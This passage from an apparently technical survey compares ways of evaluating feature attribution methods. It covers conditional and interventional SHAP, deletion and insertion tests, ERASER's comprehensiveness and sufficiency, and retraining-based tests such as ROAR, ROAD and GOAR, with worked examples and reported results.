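| Replacement | Neither known | Missed payment known | Overdraft known | Both known | Score, missed payment | Score, overdraft |
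|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interventional | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same calculation to show that conditional replacement gives credit to a feature the model never uses. In these records, an overdraft implies a missed payment, so knowing about the overdraft raises the expected output from ½ to 1.

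An unused feature can even come first. Rozenfeld gives the conditional scores for a linear model β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ whose two features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)
φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

If the model uses only the second feature (β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1), the correlation is 0.8, and the input is x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, then the scores are 0.8 and 0.2. The feature the model ignores therefore ranks above the only one it uses. Interventional replacement gives scores of 0 and 1.

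With both ways of drawing from background data, a feature's score also depends on how unusual its value is. In an example that Janzing and colleagues discuss, a model adds two independent columns, each equal to 1 or 2, and the input has a 2 in both. If 90 per cent of records have a 2 in the first column and 10 per cent have a 2 in the second, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model treats the columns alike. Janzing and colleagues defend this result because the rarer value moves the prediction further from the average.

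### The case for interventional replacement

Janzing and colleagues point out that a model is a program whose inputs cause its output. To find the effect of one cause, an experimenter sets it and leaves the others as they would have been. Setting the overdraft column to "yes" doesn't change the missed-payments column, even if the two always agree among real applicants. The absent features should therefore keep their usual distribution, as they do under interventional replacement. This argument doesn't depend on knowing how overdrafts and missed payments affect each other in the world.

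Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP scores with conditional replacement, then assumed independent features to make the calculation manageable, which turned it into interventional replacement. Janzing and colleagues think interventional replacement should have been the definition, so they object to later attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

Rozenfeld argues that conditional scores for two features average the scores from two opposite causal assumptions, even if neither is true. If missed payments cause overdrafts, one could allow only orderings in which the cause joins first. Missed payments would then score ½ and overdrafts 0. If overdrafts cause missed payments, the scores would be reversed. Averaging the two cases gives each feature ¼, which is its conditional score.

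### The case for conditional replacement

Interventional replacement can create impossible records, such as Rozenfeld's example of someone under 16 with a driving licence. The model's output on such a record is a guess, but it still counts towards the score, and anyone who controls the model can exploit this. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland objected to interventional scores in risk management because such records can make the scores for highly correlated features implausibly large. Rozenfeld replies that sparse data and poor extrapolation are practical problems with partial remedies, unlike a mistake about causation.

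Covert and colleagues argue that v(S) should be the expected prediction given the features in S, and that only conditional replacement is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. On this view, the overdraft should get credit because it carries information about the prediction.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects the disagreement to a debate about indirect influence. Some researchers want a feature to receive credit if the model can recover its information from other columns, and a regulator might agree. If a lender's model uses postcodes that closely track ethnic origin, but not ethnic origin itself, conditional scores give ethnic origin some of the credit, while interventional scores give it none. But ethnic origin could get the same conditional score if the model used it directly, so a regulator can't tell from that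 score which of the two happened.

Conditional scores are also harder to compute. Twenty yes/no columns have about a million possible combinations, so a bank with 50,000 records will often find no exact match for the values it wants to keep. The software then needs a second model of how the features relate, and errors in that model affect the scores.

Much of the dispute is about whether two models that treat every real applicant identically should get the same explanation. In the loan example, a model that used only overdrafts would make the same decisions as the one that uses only missed payments. Conditional replacement gives each feature a score of ¼ in both models. Interventional replacement distinguishes the models, but only by using applicants who have one problem without the other, and the data contain none. The case for interventional replacement is convincing when an engineer needs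 to know which column the model uses, particularly if the correlation might break down later. Rozenfeld's broader conclusion, that the conditional approach is fundamentally flawed, holds only if every explanation has to be causal. A user may instead want to know how much a fact about the applicant changes the expected prediction, which conditional scores measure.

A third option uses what is known about causes in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) scores a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its effect through other features, and divides this into a direct and an indirect part. In a model that uses income and education, education could get credit both for its direct effect on the prediction and for raising income. The scores can be misleading if the assumed causal links are wrong, and the data alone usually can't confirm those links.

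### Methods that use only real records

Some recent proposals avoid artificial inputs. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) argue that a valid explanation should come from an unmodified dataset, because a model's behaviour on other inputs is irrelevant to its normal use. This requirement rules out LIME and the usual versions of SHAP. It allows DLIME, a variant of LIME that fits its line to a cluster of real training records near the input, but DLIME leaves most of the dataset unused.

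Their own method, DFAX, uses the whole dataset. A feature's score is the density of the applicant's value among records with the same predicted class, minus its density among all other records. A value that is common among refused applicants and rare among accepted ones therefore gets a high score for a refusal. Once the model has made its predictions for the dataset, DFAX does not need to run it again. Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets of tables, text and images, and report that it was faster and more effective than existing methods.

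DFAX avoids impossible records but discards much of the information the model could provide. In the loan example, missed payments and overdrafts get the same score, and they would still do so if the model used only overdrafts. DFAX also examines each feature alone. Suppose a model predicts class 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is "yes", and "yes" and "no" are equally common for each. Every value is then equally frequent in both classes, so both features score 0, although together they determine every prediction. Li and Ting note that the method can run on the true labels instead of the predictions, and it then explains the data without any model. The scores are therefore better evidence of which values are typical of a predicted class than of how the model reached its prediction.

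## What happens to the output when the top-ranked features are removed?

If a feature ranking is accurate, removing the top-ranked features should change the model's output more than removing others would. Removal tests check this by running the model on altered inputs, so nobody has to decide in advance which features should matter. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore prefer these tests to checking whether a heatmap falls inside a box drawn around the object, since a classifier may rely on the background.

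### The deletion test

The deletion test removes features in ranked order and records how the output falls:

1. Rank the features by attribution score, highest first.
2. Starting from the top, replace a fixed share of the features with a baseline value, such as grey for pixels.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record its output for the class it originally predicted.
4. Remove the next share and run the model again, until no features are left.
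5. Plot the output against the share removed and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area means that the output fell early. For f = 2A + B×C at A = B = C = 1, removing A, B and C in turn takes the output from 3 to 1, 0 and 0. Each step removes a third of the features, so the area is ⅓ × [(3 + 1)/2 + (1 + 0)/2 + 0] = 0.83. Removing B first, then A and C, takes the output from 3 to 2, 0 and 0, and the area is 1.17.

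The sizes of the scores don't affect the area. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input give the features of f different scores, but both rank A first and get an area of 0.83.

Studies also differ in how many pixels they remove. Most remove all of them, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists some that stop at 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent. Stopping early makes sense if readers will only look at the top of the ranking, but the areas under curves that stop at different points aren't comparable.

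### The insertion test

The insertion test starts from an empty input, adds features in ranked order and records how the output rises. Here a large area is better. The table gives both tests for f:

| Order | Outputs, deletion | Area | Outputs, insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 2, 2, 3 | 1.83 |
| B, A, C | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 1.17 | 0, 0, 2, 3 | 1.17 |
| B, C, A | 3, 2, 2, 0 | 1.83 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 0.83 |
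| average of all six orders | 3, 1.67, 0.67, 0 | 1.28 | 0, 0.67, 1.67, 3 | 1.28 |

Adding features A, B and C in that order produces the same series of inputs as removing C, B and A, but in reverse. Some studies remove the least important features first and report this as a separate test, in which a good ranking keeps the output high for as long as possible. If both tests replace missing features in the same way and record the same output, they give the same area under the curve.

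Deletion penalises a ranking that overlooks duplicate evidence, and insertion penalises one that separates features which only work together. Suppose a model computes h = min(1, B + C) and ignores a third feature, D, but a ranking wrongly puts D above C. Deletion gives 1, 1, 0, 0 for the correct order, B, C, D, and 1, 1, 1, 0 for the wrong order, B, D, C. Insertion gives 0, 1, 1, 1 for both orders because B alone is enough. If the model instead computes B×C, deletion gives 1, 0, 0, 0 for both orders because removing B makes the product zero. Insertion gives 0, 0, 1, 1 for the correct order and 0, 0, 0, 1 for the wrong one.

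There is some disagreement about which test is better for images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because it starts with images close to the original, whereas insertion starts with an almost empty one. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) agrees, and adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores. According to *Making Sense of Dependence*, sharp maps do better in deletion, while spread-out maps do better in insertion because they add secondary evidence from around the image.

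Petsiuk and colleagues fill in missing pixels differently in the insertion and deletion tests. They start insertion from a blurred copy of the photograph, because pixels added to a plain canvas can form a misleading shape, such as an oval patch that the classifier may label a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings.

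### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and flipping sets

Two related measures apply to a group of top-ranked features rather than the whole ranking. They come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer:

comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without the group)
sufficiency = F(x) − F(the group alone)

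A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Low sufficiency means that the top-ranked features alone nearly reproduce the prediction. For the top feature of f, comprehensiveness is 3 − 1 = 2 and sufficiency is 3 − 2 = 1.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both needed to describe how a feature supports a prediction. In h, B scores 0 on both measures, because B alone is enough to produce the full output and removing B doesn't change it. In f, B has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 3, because it contributes to the full prediction but has no effect alone.

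The results depend on how many top-ranked words the group contains. DeYoung and colleagues first set this number to the average length of the passages that people had marked. They then averaged the results over groups containing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, which makes the measures similar to the deletion and insertion tests.

None of these measures shows whether the decision would change, which is often what an applicant wants to know. The smallest flipping set is the smallest group of features whose removal changes the decision. If a bank accepts applicants with f of at least 1.5, removing A alone can turn an acceptance into a refusal. If the bank used h instead, with a threshold of 0.5, the same change would require removing both B and C.

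Removing features in ranked order until the decision flips gives only an upper limit on the smallest number of removals needed. With the order B, A, C, the decision based on f flips after two removals, although one would be enough. Finding the true minimum can require testing every group of features. The number also depends on how close the output was to the decision threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, removing any one feature of f flips the decision. DeYoung and colleagues credit Serrano and Smith (2019) with the measure that counts erased words, and chose their own measures partly because those require fewer runs of the model.

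### Why the comparison needs a random order

Removing every feature brings the output to its baseline level whatever the order, so a falling curve alone is no evidence for a ranking. The evidence is how much faster the output falls than it would if the features were removed in random order. Even a wrong ranking can do better than random, though. For f, random orders have an average deletion area of 1.28, while the order B, A, C has a smaller area of 1.17 even though it puts the wrong feature first.

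Some well-known methods score below the random baseline. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* gives four sets of insertion scores for 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Occlusion scored below random in three of the four. In one set it scored 0.154, against 0.233 for random and 0.546 for RISE. The random baseline may do better partly because its pixels are scattered over the whole picture, which helps in insertion.

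### From pixel flipping to text

The first version of the test, pixel flipping, changed the highest-scoring pixels one by one in images whose pixels had only two values. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the 100 top-ranked squares, or 15.7 per cent of the image, with random colours. They repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They measured the average fall in the class score, called the area over the curve, so a larger area meant a better ranking.

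Researchers compared layer-wise relevance propagation, plain gradients and deconvolution (which maps activity inside the network back to the pixels) on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three collections. Several of the researchers had also developed that method, but they ran it with its earlier settings on classifiers that other people had trained.

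Plain gradients did worse than a random order on one image collection, SUN397. They beat the random order, at least at first, on the other collection of scenes, which the classifier had been trained on. Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar images. All the methods had a smaller lead over the random order on cluttered scenes than on pictures of objects, because a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere.

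The 2018 paper on RISE turned the idea into the deletion and insertion tests that most image studies now use. With the classifier ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. A deletion area of 0.108 implies a steep early fall in probability, since a straight-line fall from 1 would reach 0 once 22 per cent of the pixels were removed.

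RISE had an even lower deletion area, 0.098, on VGG16, which Petsiuk and colleagues describe as the poorer classifier. A model that starts out less confident has less probability to lose, so deletion areas can be used to compare rankings for the same model, but not to compare models. The RISE comparison did not include removing features in random order.

ERASER collected removal tests for text in one benchmark and included scores for random words for comparison. On film reviews, removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.187 on average, against 0.058 for random words. Keeping only the top words lowered it by 0.093, against 0.330 for random words. A small part of a review was therefore nearly enough for the prediction, but so was much of the rest, as with B and C in h. On pairs of short sentences, averaging 16 words or word parts in total, both drops were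 large, at 0.437 for removing the top words and 0.389 for keeping only them. Short texts have little redundancy, and their words depend on each other more, like B and C in f.

The film reviews also show why comparing a ranking with human judgment is a poor substitute for testing it by removal. Attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words, were a better match than LIME for the passages people had marked. But removing the words with the highest weights lowered the probability by only 0.129.

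### Results for images

The best-scoring method can differ between deletion and insertion. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), DeepLIFT and the ε variant of layer-wise relevance propagation had the best (lowest) deletion score on ImageNet, 0.014, compared with 0.044 for RISE. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, compared with 0.28 for the other two. This fits the explanation that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. RISE's insertion score also fell from 0.98 on small images of handwritten digits to 0.50 on ImageNet, because the classifier needs more pixels to recognise a larger picture.

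A larger comparison covers nine methods and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. In it, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, explained vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of square patches. They averaged each score over three fills: black, grey and a blurred copy of the image. They also ran the tests on 5,000 images that the classifier recognised with high confidence, with black for deletion and a blur for insertion. These are some of the results for the network with patches of 16 × 16 pixels:

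| Method | Deletion, 50,000 images | Insertion, 50,000 images | Deletion, 5,000 images | Insertion, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.241 | 0.737 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.222 | 0.741 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.196 | 0.761 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.232 | 0.856 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.147 | 0.862 |

TIS removes groups of patches and scores them by the change in the output. MDA searches for the patch order that does best on the tests themselves, and this search took nearly 14 seconds per image. AHA, the team's own method, trains a second network to produce rankings with a low deletion area and a high insertion area, and took 0.016 seconds per image.

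The classifier loses accuracy much sooner when the top-ranked features are removed first than when the lowest-ranked are. When Schinagl and colleagues removed pixels starting with those that TIS ranked highest, the classifier's accuracy averaged 17 per cent over the whole removal, compared with 72 per cent when they started with the lowest-ranked pixels.

Scores depend on the test conditions about as much as on the method. Grad-CAM's insertion score rose from 0.498 to 0.737 when the images and fill changed, more than the gap between the best and worst methods in the main comparison. TIS scored higher than MDA on insertion with the 50,000 images but clearly lower with the 5,000. The fill affects scores even when the images stay the same. Integrated Gradients had a deletion area of 0.156 with a black fill and 0.227 with a blurred one.

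AHA's good scores are weak evidence that it explains the classifier better, because it was trained on the same tests used to evaluate it. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are proxies, and they add other measures. AHA did best on one that fills in removed features differently, but MDA did slightly better on one that accounts for the size of the attribution scores. The main comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so it shows which rankings did better than others but not how much better than chance any of them did.

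### Results for tables and sales forecasts

Tables have few columns, so a removal curve has few steps and each one matters. The peer-to-peer loan experiment described earlier was a deletion test on a table. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TABSHAP*, applied the test to a language model that predicts from table rows written out as text. They used two datasets, one recording the incomes of 48,842 people with 14 features and the other covering 1,025 heart patients with 13 features. Because the input is text, they could leave out a whole entry, such as the age, without choosing a replacement value.

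Chaudhary and colleagues removed up to ten entries per record and tracked the probability of the class that the model had originally predicted. In their plots, this probability fell faster when they followed their Shapley-style ranking than when they followed a random order or a TreeSHAP ranking of a separate model made of decision trees. The TreeSHAP ranking is a useful control because it probably identifies columns that are informative for the same task, but a test of faithfulness should favour a ranking made for the model under test. They present the comparison as curves, without figures for the size of the drop, so the direction of the difference is better supported than its size.

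The tests also work when the output is a quantity instead of a class. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, studied a neural network that predicts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90 days of sales and promotions. A wrong forecast can be too high or too low, so he measured the size of the change in the forecast. His deletion curve rises as features are removed, and it rises faster with a good ranking than with a random order. In the insertion test, a good ranking should shrink the distance from the original forecast faster than a random order.

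He drew 30 series at random from 174,685 store-product combinations. The ranking beat the random order by an average of 0.217 in deletion and 0.271 in insertion, gaps that chance alone would rarely produce. When he repeated the test with five random draws of background data, the average gap ranged from 0.216 to 0.263 in deletion and from 0.269 to 0.284 in insertion, so it hardly depended on the draw.

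It is less clear which attribution method the experiment supports. The paper proposes a method that reveals groups of inputs in a fixed order and measures the change in the forecast after each group. But the tests rank individual inputs and use background data for SHAP, so they seem to evaluate SHAP's ranking.

The results also vary widely between series, with a standard deviation of 0.24 in deletion and 0.44 in insertion. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the ranking would do worse than a random order for nearly a fifth of the series in deletion and over a quarter in insertion. A store manager who wants to know why one product's forecast is high therefore can't rely on the average, and would need to run the test on that product's own series.

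## Does a drop in the output show that the ranking was right?

Removing features takes away the information they held, but it also produces an input unlike the training data, such as a photograph with grey holes. If the output drops because the input is unusual, the drop is not evidence that the ranking was right.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but new networks of the same design trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the original network probably failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

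### What the drop depends on

This comparison involves different networks, and Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think a stronger argument is needed. For a single trained model, it is clear that replacing the features caused the drop. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in the training data, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the network's random starting weights and the designer's settings.

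In their example, a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the test removes a word by replacing it with a placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training, so the network's output for it is largely arbitrary. Suppose two such networks both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but give the placeholder 0.9 and 0.2. Removing the word then lowers the output by 0.05 in one network and 0.75 in the other, although both learned the same thing about "wonderful".

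### Retraining on the damaged data

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

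"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image collections at five levels of removal, using five networks for each combination, or 1,350 in total. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random order. SmoothGrad, which averages many noisy estimates, did worse than a single estimate. Only SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients, clearly beat the random order.

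Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried the signal. They removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model, it did not fall until they began removing the informative features. ROAR therefore revealed that the ranking was bad.

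The quick fall without retraining may instead have been a correct finding about the original model. The data contained noise shared by all 16 features, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel it. For example, if x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone, x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. The model relies on x₂ even though x₂ on its own contains no information about the signal.

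A retrained model can also use evidence that the original ignored. In the earlier loan example, the lender's model uses only missed payments, but every applicant with a missed payment also has an overdraft. A correct ranking puts missed payments first. A model retrained without that column would use overdrafts and make the same decisions, so ROAR would show no drop. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may hold until a whole set of redundant features is removed, and they measure several levels of removal to detect the sudden drop. But this doesn't test the order of the features within the set.

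*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when Integrated Gradients supplied the ranking, accuracy on small photographs did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. ROAR alone can't show whether this happened because the ranking was poor or because the remaining pixels contained the same information.

### The shape of the hole

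Retraining also lets the new network classify images by which pixels are missing. If the removed pixels are exactly those of the bird, they leave a bird-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognise. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the positions of missing pixels give a retrained model extra cues.

Rong and colleagues analysed this leak in 2022 and introduced ROAD ("remove and debias"). ROAD fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the gap's outline hard to detect (Park, Seo and colleagues, *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, 2024). This works only for images, because neighbouring columns of a table don't resemble each other as neighbouring pixels do.

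Even when the outline of a hole is hidden, its shape affects how much damage it does. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in two ways. A retrained network reached 71 per cent accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 28 per cent when they formed one random rectangle. A large hole can cover a whole bird, while scattered holes leave part of every feature visible. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a much better explanation than the scattered pixels, although neither depended on the model and so neither explains its decisions.

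Smooth heatmaps benefit in the same way. Song and colleagues blurred attributions from several methods and compared the results across 81 combinations of dataset, method and level of removal. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of them and the ROAD result in 78, though some of the differences were small. They argue that blurring can't add information about the model, so a better score doesn't prove that a map is more informative.

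Their proof uses two independent yes/no features and a label equal to the first. If an attribution ranks the first feature top in a random half of the records, a model retrained without each record's top-ranked feature is right 75 per cent of the time. If a fixed list always puts the first feature top, whatever the model does, the retrained model's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, which is chance. The fixed list gets the better ROAR score although it contains no information about the model.

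The blurring result is weaker evidence than the rectangle result. Blurring adds no information about the model, but it may sometimes make the ranking of pixels more accurate, just as averaging several noisy readings can give a better estimate. The rectangle contained no information about the model.

### Training on randomly masked inputs

Another remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing features before the test. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each text to the training data, with 50 to 95 per cent of its words removed at random. Texts with missing words were then much more like the model's training data. Its accuracy on them rose by up to 22.9 percentage points, while its accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average.

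Training on masked texts also changed the scores of the explanations. Hase and colleagues searched at random for words that would be sufficient for the prediction on their own. On pairs of short sentences, keeping only those words raised the ordinary model's confidence by 1.54 points but lowered that of the model trained on masked texts by 15.38 points. Hase and colleagues attribute the ordinary model's better score to its behaviour on incomplete texts. It is easier to find words that push a model's confidence to an extreme when the model was never trained on such texts.

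Two other methods train models on randomly masked inputs, so the shape of the mask can't reveal the class. Eval-X trains a separate evaluation model, hiding each pixel with a probability of one half, while F-Fidelity (2025) fine-tunes a model. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) lists F-Fidelity among the methods that make removal tests less vulnerable to off-distribution inputs.

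However, the test may no longer describe the original model. Hase and colleagues raise this objection to Eval-X, whose evaluation model may rely on different features from the model in use. Their own version avoids the problem only if the developer deploys the model trained on masked inputs, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model.

### The sign of the scores

ROAR removes the features with the highest scores, so features with large negative scores stay in the input. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) shows that these remaining features can reveal the class to the retrained model. Suppose round ears appear in pictures of both bears and mice but are more typical of bears. ROAR removes the ears from the bear pictures, where they count towards "bear", but leaves them in the mouse pictures, where they count against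 "mouse". Only the mouse pictures then show round ears, so a retrained network can identify a mouse from the ears alone. The attribution gets a bad ROAR score even though it may have been right in every picture.

Cai and colleagues tested two remedies. One removes features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. The other keeps only the top-ranked features and counts high accuracy as success. To save computation, they also retrained only the network's last layer on a tenth of the data, which was about 100 times faster and changed less of the original model.

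When ROAR removed 90 per cent of the pixels, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than a random order. When the test kept the top-ranked pixels instead, Integrated Gradients consistently did best of the three. The effect of signs may also help to explain the original ROAR results, because the two successful methods used squares and variances, which are never negative.

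The argument about signs is convincing, but the evidence for the new tests is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to do best because of its theoretical properties, and when it did, they took this as support for the tests. When it did no better than random on Swin, a vision transformer, they looked for the fault in Integrated Gradients, although the result could equally count against the tests.

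### Weakening features instead of removing them

Park and colleagues object to removing features completely. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. Accuracy then falls only when both pixels are removed, so a retraining test gives the same result whichever pixel ranks first.

Their alternative, GOAR, weakens all the features together. It subtracts the attribution from the input in increasing amounts, so features with large scores change most. A generative model turns each result back into a realistic input. GOAR then retrains the classifier and counts the examples the classifier has misclassified at any stage.

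Park and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to correct attributions. ROAR and ROAD gave the same results at every noise level, while GOAR gave worse results for noisier attributions. They also used home-loan data and a transparent model whose important features were known, and correlated each test's results with six measures of how well the attributions agreed with those features. The correlations ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 for GOAR and from −0.80 to −0.41 for ROAR, so attributions that agreed less with the known features tended to do better in ROAR.

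But GOAR seems to suit some attributions more than others. Subtracting a gradient from the input makes sense because a gradient is a direction in which the input can move. A Shapley value is a share of the output, and subtracting part of a probability from a pixel's brightness has no clear meaning. This may be why plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best in GOAR on every kind of data. Cai and colleagues add that using a generative model means giving up precise control over what the test removes. Park and colleagues accept that removing whole pixels can be reasonable if the aim is only to rank them, but a test that can't distinguish two rankings is weak for that purpose too.

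### Winning the score without explaining the model

A ranking can also do well because someone designed it for the test. One crude way is to try many random groups of words and keep the one with the best score. Hase and colleagues found that, with a limit of about 1,000 model runs per explanation, this random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons.

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a second network, Ra-NEM, directly on the insertion and deletion areas, as the developers of AHA did. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, the difference between the two areas averaged 0.494 for Ra-NEM and 0.422 for RISE. Ra-NEM scored best on three of the classifiers but came fifth on VGG16.

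They defend the curves as a target on the grounds that these are widely accepted measures of whether an attribution reflects the model. To make Ra-NEM less dependent on one version of the test, they used three fills and varied the number of removed features during training. Ra-NEM also did well on other measures. On ResNet50, changing the decision required removing 16.8 per cent of the input with Ra-NEM's ranking, compared with 24.2 per cent with RISE's. But this is another removal test, with zeros as the fill, so it isn't independent support.

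Møller and colleagues also point out that a single ranking can be best at every size only if the best group of each size contains the best smaller groups. Even a simple function, such as the larger of 0.6A and B×C, can violate this condition. When every feature equals 1 and the baseline is all zeros, the best single feature is A, but the best pair is B and C. The ranking with the best area is then a compromise between group sizes, and it can put the wrong features first for the size a reader cares about.

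Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, examined what happens inside a network when a ranking scores well on the insertion test. For each photograph, they searched for the ranking with the best insertion score. On ResNet50, these rankings reached an insertion area of 0.849, against 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but their heatmaps were noisy and fragmented. Their deletion area was also worse, at 0.207 against 0.139.

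To check how the network produced these outputs, Zhang and McMillan switched off some of its channels, the internal units that each respond to a certain pattern. For each photograph, they switched off the channels that mattered most to the original prediction until its probability had halved, then repeated the insertion test. Grad-CAM kept 43 per cent of its insertion area, but the optimised rankings kept 82 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels made almost no difference. The optimised rankings had therefore raised the output largely through other channels, a failure that Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

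They reduced it by limiting the search to changes that kept the network's internal activity close to its activity on the original photograph. The insertion area fell to 0.590, which was still above Grad-CAM's, and only 42 per cent of it remained with the channels off.

This is strong evidence that a high insertion score can come from a different calculation than the one that produced the original prediction. But on a vision transformer, a version of the check that hid image patches couldn't distinguish the optimised rankings from those of AttnLRP, an ordinary attribution method. Zhang and McMillan also note that switching off channels can put a network into an unnatural internal state, so the off-distribution objection applies to their check too.

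### Different fills and conflicting results

The choice of fill can change how far apart the methods appear, even when no one is deliberately trying to score well on the test. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, Møller and colleagues found that Ra-NEM led RISE by 0.199 when they replaced pixels with zeros in both curves, but by only 0.063 when they used a blurred copy of the image. The three methods they compared still ranked in the same order for all three fills.

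Text has the same problem. Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen words in five ways. On sentences from film reviews, replacing the words with a vector of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing them with a placeholder. The best options were the placeholder and a setting that makes the network ignore the removed words. Training on masked texts almost eliminated the differences.

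The choice of test can matter even more. These are the results for three gradient methods:

| Test | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient and SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR, large image collections (Hooker and colleagues) | no better than random | no better than random; SmoothGrad worse than the plain gradient |
| Keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining, small image collections (Cai and colleagues) | best of the three | behind Integrated Gradients |
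| GOAR, images and tables (Park and colleagues) | behind the other two | best |
| Deletion, ResNet50 on ImageNet (Zhang and McMillan) | 0.065, the best of all methods | 0.125 and 0.117 |
| Insertion, same network and images (Zhang and McMillan) | 0.154, the worst of all methods | 0.257 and 0.395 |

The first three rows come from different models and data, which may account for some of the conflict. But the last two rows use the same network and images, and Integrated Gradients ranks first in one and last in the other. This fits the earlier finding that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. The pattern of damage may also matter. Removing scattered pixels covers the photograph with specks, and the experiment with random pixels showed that specks can badly disrupt a network. A low deletion area could therefore partly reflect the pattern of damage instead of the importance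 of the pixels.

### What a removal test can still establish

A removal test measures how one model responds when certain features are set to a chosen value, which is sometimes what the user needs to know. If a hospital's software enters a zero whenever a blood test is missing, setting that column to zero shows how a missing test would affect the prediction. The result is useful even if the model saw no such records in training, because it will receive them in use.

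A drop supports the ranking only if it is larger than the drop from an equally strange input. If a heatmap highlights one large patch, removing scattered random pixels is a poor comparison, because the shape of the removed area affects the size of the drop. Removing a patch of the same shape from another part of the picture would be a fairer comparison.

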